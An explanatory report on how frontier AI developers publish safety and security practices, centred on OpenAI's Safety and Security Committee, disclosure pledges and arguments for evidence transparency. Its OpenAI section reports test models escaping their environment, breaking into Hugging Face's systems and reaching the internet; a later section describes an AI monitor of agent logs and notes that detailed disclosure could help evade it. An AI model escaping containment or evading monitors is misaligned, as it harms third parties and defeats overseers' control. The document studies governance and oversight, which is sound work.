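# Publishing AI developers' safety and security practices: the case for it, the case against it, and how outsiders judge it

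## What AI developers have promised to publish

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish a good deal about how they try to keep those models safe and secure. They describe which dangers they test for, what the tests found, how they protect their systems from theft and who in the company can hold back a release. Many of these disclosures began as voluntary promises. Seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023, and sixteen made another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since made some of the promised documents mandatory.

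A *transparency pledge* is a developer's public promise to publish information about its safety or security practices. *Disclosure* is making that information available, whether or not anyone uses it. *Accountability* means that the developer must explain its conduct to someone who can check the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. Outsiders can tell whether a company has disclosed a document much more easily than whether it is accountable to anyone. People who argue about transparency pledges often disagree about how much accountability disclosure brings.

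### The documents

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. One threshold in the current version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain filters on dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

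A *system card* (some companies say model card) accompanies the release of a particular model and describes the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one for its o1 model in December 2024. System cards usually include the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Some developers also publicly describe their *security practices*, the measures that protect their models, code and internal systems from outsiders and insiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company encrypts its models in storage and in transit, uses access controls such as approval by more than one person, screens staff and contractors, and undergoes outside audits. The framework does not specify the settings of these measures, such as how many people must approve access or who they are.

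AI developers less often publish the recommendations of a *board safety committee*, a group of company directors responsible for overseeing safety and security decisions. The main example is OpenAI, which announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and published the committee's recommendations that September.

An *incident report* records what went wrong, why, and what the developer did about it. Under OpenAI's framework, staff detect a possible incident, judge its severity, look for the cause and limit the damage, then work out whether the law requires the company to report it. Legally required reports go to the authorities, so the public may never see them, even if it can read the procedure.

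A *whistleblowing policy* tells employees how to raise concerns and how they are protected if they do. OpenAI was the first company of its kind to publish one, in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. This followed a public row over non-disclosure agreements that appeared to require staff to seek permission before going to regulators, though OpenAI rejected that reading. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised policy in January 2026 that gives employees an anonymous reporting line and the right to go to government agencies, and bans retaliation against them. They still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the whistleblower group AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies, called the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

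### Model weights

Much of the argument about security concerns a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights needs only some code and enough computing power to run the model.

A stolen copy is more dangerous than an ordinary user's account. The developer's filters, its monitoring of users and its power to ban them all depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. A thief runs the copy somewhere else, without any of that. The thief can also train the copy further, to remove the refusals that the developer trained in, and the developer cannot call it back. (Some developers release the weights of certain models for anyone to download. The concern here is with weights that a company means to keep.)

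Anthropic treats both stolen weights and misuse of its products as routes to catastrophic harm. Its recommendations for the whole industry grow stricter as models grow more capable. If a model could help people with basic training make known weapons, its developer should take precautions against opportunistic theft. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, its developer should make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Once a model can automate top-level research, its developer should be able to argue that neither a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

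Companies also have a commercial reason to guard weights, since a rival with a copy gets the product of very expensive training for free. Both motives favour protecting the weights. But when a company withholds details of its defences, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether it is denying help to thieves or sparing itself embarrassment.

### Descriptions, promises and results

The documents mix three kinds of statement, often on one page, and a reader has to check each kind in a different way.

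OpenAI's statement about encrypting its weights describes its present practice. The evidence is inside the company, so outsiders can check the statement only by going in to look or by relying on an auditor who has. Such a description can also become outdated. Anthropic addresses this by promising that when it describes a safeguard in one of its periodic risk reports, it will either keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy departures.

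Readers can judge a company's promise about its future conduct only by later comparing what it did with what it wrote, and only if the wording was definite enough. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a fairly good example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding *jailbreaks*, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method was to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. In October 2026 Anthropic reported the goal complete, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison, so outsiders could see what would count as failure, although Anthropic measured the result itself.

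Promises also differ in how firmly they bind. Anthropic separates its commitments from its roadmap goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and from its recommendations for the industry. It expects to meet some of those recommendations but states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. A reader who mistakes a recommendation for a commitment will wrongly think Anthropic broke a promise if it doesn't follow that recommendation. Anthropic also revises its policy. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and keeps the earlier ones online with the changes marked, so readers can find the wording that applied on a given day.

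Reports of results state what a test or an investigation found, and checking them means repeating the test or examining the evidence behind it. Anthropic published one such report, its *Risk Report* (2026), in August, after removing passages it considered sensitive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined one part of the report with access to a private version and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have struggled to reach that second judgement.

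### From the White House to Seoul, and into law

The first major promises of this kind to a government are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies undertook to:

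1. red-team their models, with their own staff and outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers;
2. work toward sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. invest in protecting proprietary and unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
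5. develop ways for users to tell when audio or visual content comes from an AI system;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Only the sixth commitment is a promise to publish. Under the first, companies agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, but in the reports that the sixth requires. The third obliges a company to limit access to weights to people whose jobs need it, run a programme for detecting insider threats and store the weights securely, but not to tell the public how it does these things. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who scored the sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments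 to the White House?*, acknowledge that a company could have kept most of its commitments without leaving any public evidence.

Even the sixth commitment had limits. Companies promised to publish a report for each significant new public release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal effects and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose, and each company decided which findings those were. The July text applied the commitments only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including GPT-4, so they did not cover a new model just behind the leaders. The September wording, as Wang and colleagues note, set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model instead. Nobody was assigned to monitor compliance.

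Earlier promises had covered reports on finished models, but at Seoul companies promised to publish the rules by which they decide whether to build and release models. The UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea in May 2024, counted sixteen signatories, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the company reduces them, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the thresholds.

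The signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried all this out, except where information would increase risk or was commercially sensitive and releasing it would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. This is an early form of *tiered disclosure*, in which the public gets a summary while regulators, auditors or evaluators see the sensitive detail. Again, each company applies the exceptions to itself, and the text names no one to settle disputes over them.

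The White House signatories intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, and some regulation now does. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Developers have also continued to make voluntary pledges. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that leading developers signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that includes outside auditors and board committees. Several of the same companies agreed to ten further principles in December, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

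### A company reports on its own pledges

In February 2025, just before the summit in France, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report on the promises it made at Seoul and at an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England. OpenAI did not name the White House commitments in it, though the Seoul text repeats most of them as "best practices".

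The evidence is strongest on system cards. OpenAI listed six that it had released, from the image generator DALL·E 3 to the web-browsing agent Operator in January 2025, and anyone can read them. It also reported that the American and British AI safety institutes had tested two of its models, which the institutes could contradict if it were false.

The company was much vaguer about security. It cited "significant investments" in safeguards for its research systems and unreleased weights, along with strict access controls and tests in which hired experts try to break in. These statements describe present practice but give no figures or findings that a reader could test. OpenAI likewise stated that its board committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, but did not say whether the committee had ever done so.

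OpenAI answered the Seoul demand for thresholds with a scoring rule. It rates each model's risk before and after safeguards, and it "currently" deploys only models that score "medium" or below once safeguards are in place. A model that scores above "high" may not be developed further. OpenAI words the rule as a description of what it does, but the rule matters only as a promise about the next dangerous model, and in the same document OpenAI said it would revise the framework later that year.

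OpenAI arranged the update by theme rather than by commitment, and it reported none of the commitments as late, partial or unmet. That may well have been accurate, but to check, a reader has to compare the update with the Seoul text and find any gaps without help from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues recommend a stricter report, published six months after a company makes its commitments, that states what the company did for each one.

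### Three views of publication

Views on these promises fall roughly into three camps. The first wants developers to publish as much as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for publishing, which are that other companies can adopt safety methods once they are public and that detailed analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the industry. The second camp would keep security details private, because a description of how a company guards its weights would also help anyone trying to steal them. The third warns against mistaking disclosure for accountability, since a company can publish at length and change nothing. Wang and colleagues observe that a public commitment can itself create the illusion of significant action.

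These positions partly overlap. Hardly anyone wants passwords published or system cards abolished, and a person can hold both the second and third views. They differ mainly on three questions of fact. The first is whether outsiders can judge a developer from its documents. If they can, the case for publishing more is strong; if the decisive evidence stays inside the company, publishing more may add little. The second is whether developers keep their published commitments when doing so works against their interests, for instance when a rival is about to release a better model. The third is what law and outside investigation add that a company's own publications cannot.

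## Publishing a board committee's recommendations: the OpenAI case

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, when the company had just begun training its next frontier model. Weeks earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had dissolved an AI safety team, and several senior safety staff had left, as Fortune (2024) reported. They included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI as he left.

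Directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the new committee. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of security, safety systems and alignment. The committee's first job was to review the company's safety processes, so many of its members were reviewing their own work.

OpenAI (2024) gave the committee 90 days to evaluate and develop those processes, after which it would advise the full board. Once the board had considered the advice, the company would publish "an update on adopted recommendations", as far as safety and security allowed. This was a narrower promise than publishing the committee's report, because outsiders might never hear of advice the board rejected. The company also set no date for publication. The 90 days ran out on 26 August, and the update appeared on 16 September.

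### What OpenAI published in September 2024

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) is a short web post covering five areas: governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations, and a single safety framework. OpenAI wrote that it was adopting the committee's recommendations in all five. But the post is the company's own account of the advice. It never quotes the committee's recommendations, and it doesn't separate them from what OpenAI was already doing, so readers cannot tell how many the committee made or whether the board softened any of them.

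The main statements in the post fall into three groups, according to how far along each step was on the day OpenAI published it:

| Area | Done | Under way | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model | | An independent committee under Zico Kolter; briefings on major releases; authority, with the full board, to delay a release |
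| Security | | Dividing up internal information so that each employee sees less of it; hiring for round-the-clock security teams; "carefully evaluating" an information-sharing centre | Adapting security as threats change |
| Transparency | System cards for GPT-4o and o1-preview | | "Look for more ways to share and explain our safety work" |
| Outside organisations | Agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes | New arrangements with independent testers; research with Los Alamos National Laboratory | More independent testing; leading a push for industry standards |
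| Single framework | A reorganisation of research, safety and policy teams | Building on existing launch procedures | A framework with clearly defined criteria for launching a model, which the committee would approve |

The finished work is weak evidence of what the review changed. For instance, OpenAI said it had "long published" system cards, so the committee cannot have prompted them.

The post's governance section is its most definite. OpenAI named the committee's four members: Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo; Seligman; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman was no longer on the committee, though the post does not mention his departure. OpenAI also gave the committee the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, and anyone could later ask whether the committee had used it.

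The transparency section leaves outsiders little to ask about. OpenAI could keep its promise to "look for more ways" to share its work without sharing anything more. Similarly, it could evaluate the information-sharing centre, through which AI companies would warn one another about attacks, and then decide to do nothing. OpenAI could have promised to decide by a given month and publish its reasons without revealing anything to an attacker. The post contains no deadline for any future step.

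Even the power to delay a release was unclear in one respect. The committee was to exercise it "along with the full board", on which Altman still sat, which left open who would prevail if the committee's four members wanted to hold back a model and the other directors wanted to release it. The answer may be in a board resolution dated 15 September 2024, the day before the post, which set out the committee's authority. Outsiders know of that resolution because California's attorney general quoted a sentence from it a year later.

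### Whether to publish advice to a board

The best argument for publishing such recommendations is that other people can then ask what became of them. An employee who sees the company ignoring one can cite the published text. Officials can build on the recommendations, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California did in 2025 when they wrote the committee's powers into their agreements with OpenAI. Investors can use them too. A commentary in Fortune (2026) urged the American securities regulator to pause or attach conditions to OpenAI's planned share offering until the company disclosed more about its governance. One complaint was that OpenAI's articles of incorporation give the nonprofit sole authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining them.

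Asking a question doesn't guarantee an answer, and accountability needs somebody who can insist on one. But even a regulator or court with that power has to know what to ask for.

Publication also makes it harder for a board to drop advice quietly, because outsiders can notice when a published recommendation lapses. This depends heavily on the wording, though. OpenAI would be breaking a published promise if it stopped holding briefings for the committee, but it is hard to say what promise it would break if it stopped considering an information-sharing centre.

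One argument against publication is that directors will write less candidly. A member who expects the public to read a report may soften a criticism of the chief executive, or save it for a conversation that leaves no record. Kolter relied on a similar argument in 2025, when the Associated Press asked whether the committee had ever halted a release. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. But a committee can publish its conclusions and keep its discussions private. Kolter did give the number of formal requests for delay when he testified in court the following May, and disclosing that number seems unlikely to inhibit anyone in a meeting.

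Lawyers also worry that publication could hurt the company in court. In American courts, a company can generally withhold its lawyers' advice from an opponent, but it may lose that protection if it publishes the advice. A published recommendation to fix a weakness could also help someone who later sues over that weakness. Lawsuits are a real risk for OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026. A company can address the first problem by keeping legal advice in a separate document, because the protection covers what lawyers and clients tell each other, not the underlying facts. The second problem is harder to solve, and it is an uncomfortable reason to give in public because it amounts to not wanting anyone to be able to prove what the directors knew.

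Security is a better reason for withholding recommendations, at least temporarily. If a committee advises the company to close a particular gap in its defences, publishing the advice would show attackers where the gap is. The company can wait until it has closed the gap, or show the details only to a regulator or an auditor. In OpenAI's case, security might explain why the company gave few details about dividing up internal information, but not why it was vague about transparency.

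Finally, a summary can make the review and the company's response look better than they were. Readers who learn that a company is adopting recommendations in five areas may wrongly assume that the review was thorough and the response complete, which would leave them worse informed than if they had read nothing. But even a flattering summary puts claims on record that people can check later, as they can now by comparing OpenAI's conduct with the September post. A better remedy than withholding the summary would be for the committee to sign its own statement, giving the number of recommendations it made, how many the board declined and how many the committee was withholding for security reasons. Candour, privilege and security are all grounds for leaving things out of that statement, but they give little reason for the company's management to write it.

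### The attorneys general and the committee's independence

The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had long controlled the business. OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Two attorneys general had a say because they supervise charities: Delaware's, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California's, where it operates. Both agreed not to object, on conditions. The main ones for the committee, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are these:

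- On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend that company's board meetings and receives its information on safety.
- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
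- A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy.
- Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The for-profit company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. Even if they did, that authority is now much harder to take away. OpenAI's board could presumably have narrowed it before with another unpublished resolution. Now the nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before any material change, a San Francisco court settles disputes,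 and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum also drops the words "along with the full board" and gives the power to halt releases to the committee itself.

Opponents of the reorganisation disagreed about how much this mattered. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had fought the plan, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, mostly because of the terms on safety and security. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, whom O'Brien interviewed, thought it was too early to tell whether the commitments would be "a really big deal" or just words on paper.

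The committee is independent of Altman but not entirely of the company. In late 2025, its other three members sat on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Those directors must consider shareholders' interests in company decisions outside safety and security, so they have to keep their two roles separate, and the memorandum requires annual training on this. In July 2026, the Foundation added two more directors who serve on both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

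On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, until 2021 and later evaluated models for the American government. He is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit board, so his appointment appears to meet the condition about a second separate director, roughly seven weeks before the deadline. He also has technical expertise that most of the other members lack. He still holds his government post, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

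In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It is hard to judge his own committee this way, because outsiders cannot easily verify its behaviour.

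### Known uses of the power to delay

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed the model. He reported no pushback.

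This is evidence that the power exists in practice, and it counts against Weissman's charge that the nonprofit never imposed itself. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what concerns. Kolter spoke of requests, while the committee has authority under the memorandum to *require* measures. If management agreed each time, nobody has yet seen what happens when it refuses. In September 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that OpenAI had decided to shelve an Astra model, but that decision came too late to be either of the two cases.

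A power over releases may also come too late in a model's life. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The dangerous decisions in that case were about testing rather than release. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

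OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company has not said whether the committee played any part beforehand. The approval right in the 2025 memorandum might well have covered decisions about testing. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has published neither the contract that creates the right nor an explanation of what counts as a safety and security decision. There is also no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff to find out what is happening inside the company.

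California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is better placed to find out. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes his subpoena. On 16 November 2026, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* reported that he had sued the company, blaming a lack of safeguards for the attack.

### What became of the other recommendations

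The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, partly follows up on the company's 2024 security plans. It lists round-the-clock incident response among OpenAI's capabilities, which fits the plan to expand the security teams. It does not report whether OpenAI carried out its plan to divide up internal information, and it does not mention an information-sharing centre. It also states that OpenAI runs models in isolated environments with restricted outward connections "by default". That same month, according to Not For Private Gain, models in training were finding a way out onto the internet. The description of the default may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how well the isolation worked.

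OpenAI has published more about its safety work since 2024. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors models from training to release, and how it handles incidents. It is hard to credit the committee's advice for all of this, since the law now requires some of it. OpenAI has also published little about the committee itself. Most of what outsiders know about the committee's powers and their use comes from the attorneys general and from Kolter's testimony. The first annual report on the company's mission could change that. It had not appeared by September 2026, when the campaign Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use it to explain when the committee had intervened and what resources it had.

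The recommendation on outside organisations has had the clearest follow-up. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were beginning assessments from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that include a secure site, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. This goes well beyond "explore more opportunities for independent testing". OpenAI commits to less in its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it writes only that it "may" seek input from external experts.

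OpenAI has departed furthest from the 2024 text on the plan for a single framework, and now has two. The older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what the law requires. The company describes them as overlapping and uses both. In 2024 it promised a framework that the committee would approve. Under the 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal department oversees changes, and OpenAI will present material updates to the committee "for oversight". The document doesn't mention the committee anywhere else, even in its section on who is responsible for managing risk, which refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*.

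That older framework was out of date. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, so it reflected neither the new corporate structure nor the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow. It also left the safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger for a later revision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that level for the first time, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had begun rewriting the framework in August, after the Hugging Face attack.

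The teams that OpenAI reorganised in 2024 to carry out the plan have also changed again. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree that separate leaders handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

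## The case for publishing as much as possible

In September 2026, after several company leaders had called for slower AI development, much of the discussion turned to how outside evaluators could verify that companies were keeping their promises. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this was premature because companies had not yet produced enough evidence for verification to mean much.

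Cotra's remedy is *evidence transparency*, which means that people who investigate the risk of losing control of AI should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could examine the evidence and form their own view on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluator's judgement. Cotra applies the principle mainly to outside investigators, but also says companies should publish far more evidence themselves.

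### More evidence before more auditing

An auditor needs a definite claim to check. Cotra argues that companies' statements about loss-of-control risk are too "high-level and imprecise" for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

Suppose a company reports that its model scored well on an alignment test. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test and reported the score accurately. But Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on such tests. Even a fully successful audit could leave everyone knowing no more about the risk. So Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, starting from an important question and looking for several kinds of evidence about it, whether or not the company has made a claim.

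In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of its staff about their use of its models as part of its argument about automated research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no fault with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, so an auditor who checked only for accurate reporting might have passed the report. METR could find the weakness because Anthropic had described the survey.

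Other evaluators start from the developer's safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days after Cotra's essay, proposes that evaluators inside a company verify or falsify these claims, as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. The two approaches overlap in practice, because a developer that makes a claim precise enough to be proved false will usually have to produce some evidence for it. Apollo's method lets everyone know what would count as failure, but it directs attention to dangers somebody has already thought of. Cotra's approach is better suited to finding the others.

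### Who would use the evidence

Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who study other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies monitor their models or train them to behave well. But these documents rarely contain enough detail for a reader to copy a method and test whether it works on another company's systems. Social and legal obstacles make it very hard for competitors to share the details privately, and Cotra reports that people who have tried to arrange this found it difficult. That leaves publication as the main way for companies to learn from one another.

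Other companies can benefit from a published safeguard even if only a handful of people at each one read about it, but those readers need a great deal of detail and the time to use it. A company hurrying to release its next model may decide that it cannot spare anyone to build a better safeguard, in which case the company that published has given away its work without making anyone else safer.

Publication would also help scientists outside the companies contribute to discussions of safety standards. Cotra argues that they struggle to do so now because company staff know so much more than they do. A catastrophe would harm these scientists as much as anyone, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Cotra therefore expects that standards written with their help would strike a very different balance between safety and speed.

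Cotra gave a practical example in July in the essay *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about the risks from AI agents they use internally. Each question had to be obviously connected to those risks. METR could ask whether any model did its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said no. It could not ask them to "describe your training process in detail", so it was unlikely to discover a danger it had not anticipated. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and then for months only a small group within METR could discuss them. When the group was allowed to talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many new considerations.

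That last detail, although it comes from a participant, is good evidence for the value of outside science. But the peers who helped were specialists, and most people could not have given that help. If no specialist examines the published evidence, the company's interpretation will go unchallenged.

Finally, publishing more would let readers judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends two months inside a company and publishes only a brief verdict, readers can't tell how good the work was. Cotra argues that if evaluators had to explain their evidence and methods, companies would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. Anthropic (2026) raises a similar worry in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at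 random. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September 2026, recommends that evaluators working inside companies publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

Critics already use what evaluators disclose. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) quoted this against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concluded that METR is not. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined a published standard for evaluators' independence and found that its employment check misses pending job offers, so a developer could offer an evaluator a job during an evaluation.

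Evaluators also disclose the terms on which they work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, told readers that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but had redacted nothing. Such statements help readers decide how far to trust an evaluator, but readers also need the evidence to judge whether the evaluator reasoned well. If nobody examines the terms or the evidence, an evaluator's name on a report can reassure people without good reason.

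### One safeguard at three levels of detail

How much a company must publish depends on which of these readers it wants to help. For example, a company whose AI agents write and run code internally might use a second AI model, the monitor, to read a log of what each agent does and alert staff to anything suspicious. The table describes such a monitor in three ways, with invented figures.

| Description | What it contains | What a reader can do with it |
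|---|---|---|
| Vague | "We monitor our AI agents and respond to suspicious behaviour." | Note that the company claims to have a monitor |
| Useful | The monitor reads 95% of agents' sessions. In a test, staff planted 200 harmful actions and the monitor flagged 160. Someone looks at a typical alert within two hours. | Compare the company with others, ask about the 40 missed actions, and check next year whether the figures have improved |
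| Replicable | All of the above, plus the monitor's instructions, the model it runs on, the level of suspicion that triggers an alert, the 200 planted actions and the code for the test | Build the same monitor at another company, repeat the test and find out whether the monitor works there |

The useful description would satisfy a legislator and most journalists. An outside scientist could do a fair amount with it, but might suspect that the planted actions were too easy to spot and would need to see them to check. Rival engineers need the replicable version, which takes the most work to prepare and would also most help anyone trying to evade the monitor.

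METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) falls somewhere between vague and useful. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Another organisation could borrow the idea, but it would have to work out the procedures itself and could not tell how often the system fails. In August 2026, METR (2026) provided some of that missing evidence by describing two of its own security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave them paid access to public models, and had later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believed they obtained no sensitive information, but thought it valuable for others to see what such incidents look like in practice.

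### Quoting promises and comparing companies

When a company publishes a promise, people can quote it if the company falls short. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers took up Google's delay in releasing documentation for Gemini 2.5 because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the company's first assessments that November but pointed out that they fell short of the pledge, which OpenAI had not mentioned when announcing them.

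A company can quietly replace a promise with a weaker one if nobody is checking. If the original promise was published, one attentive reader with an audience can quote it and point out the change. This may only embarrass the company, and some companies can tolerate a lot of embarrassment.

Customers and legislators also need to compare companies. A hospital choosing between two models learns little from two long safety reports that measure different things, so the companies would have to answer the same questions in roughly the same form. Even then, few hospitals would read the reports, and most customers would depend on somebody else to make the comparison. The Stanford article does this by scoring 13 companies on a common set of questions. The scores also show policymakers what the whole industry leaves undisclosed, such as information about training data.

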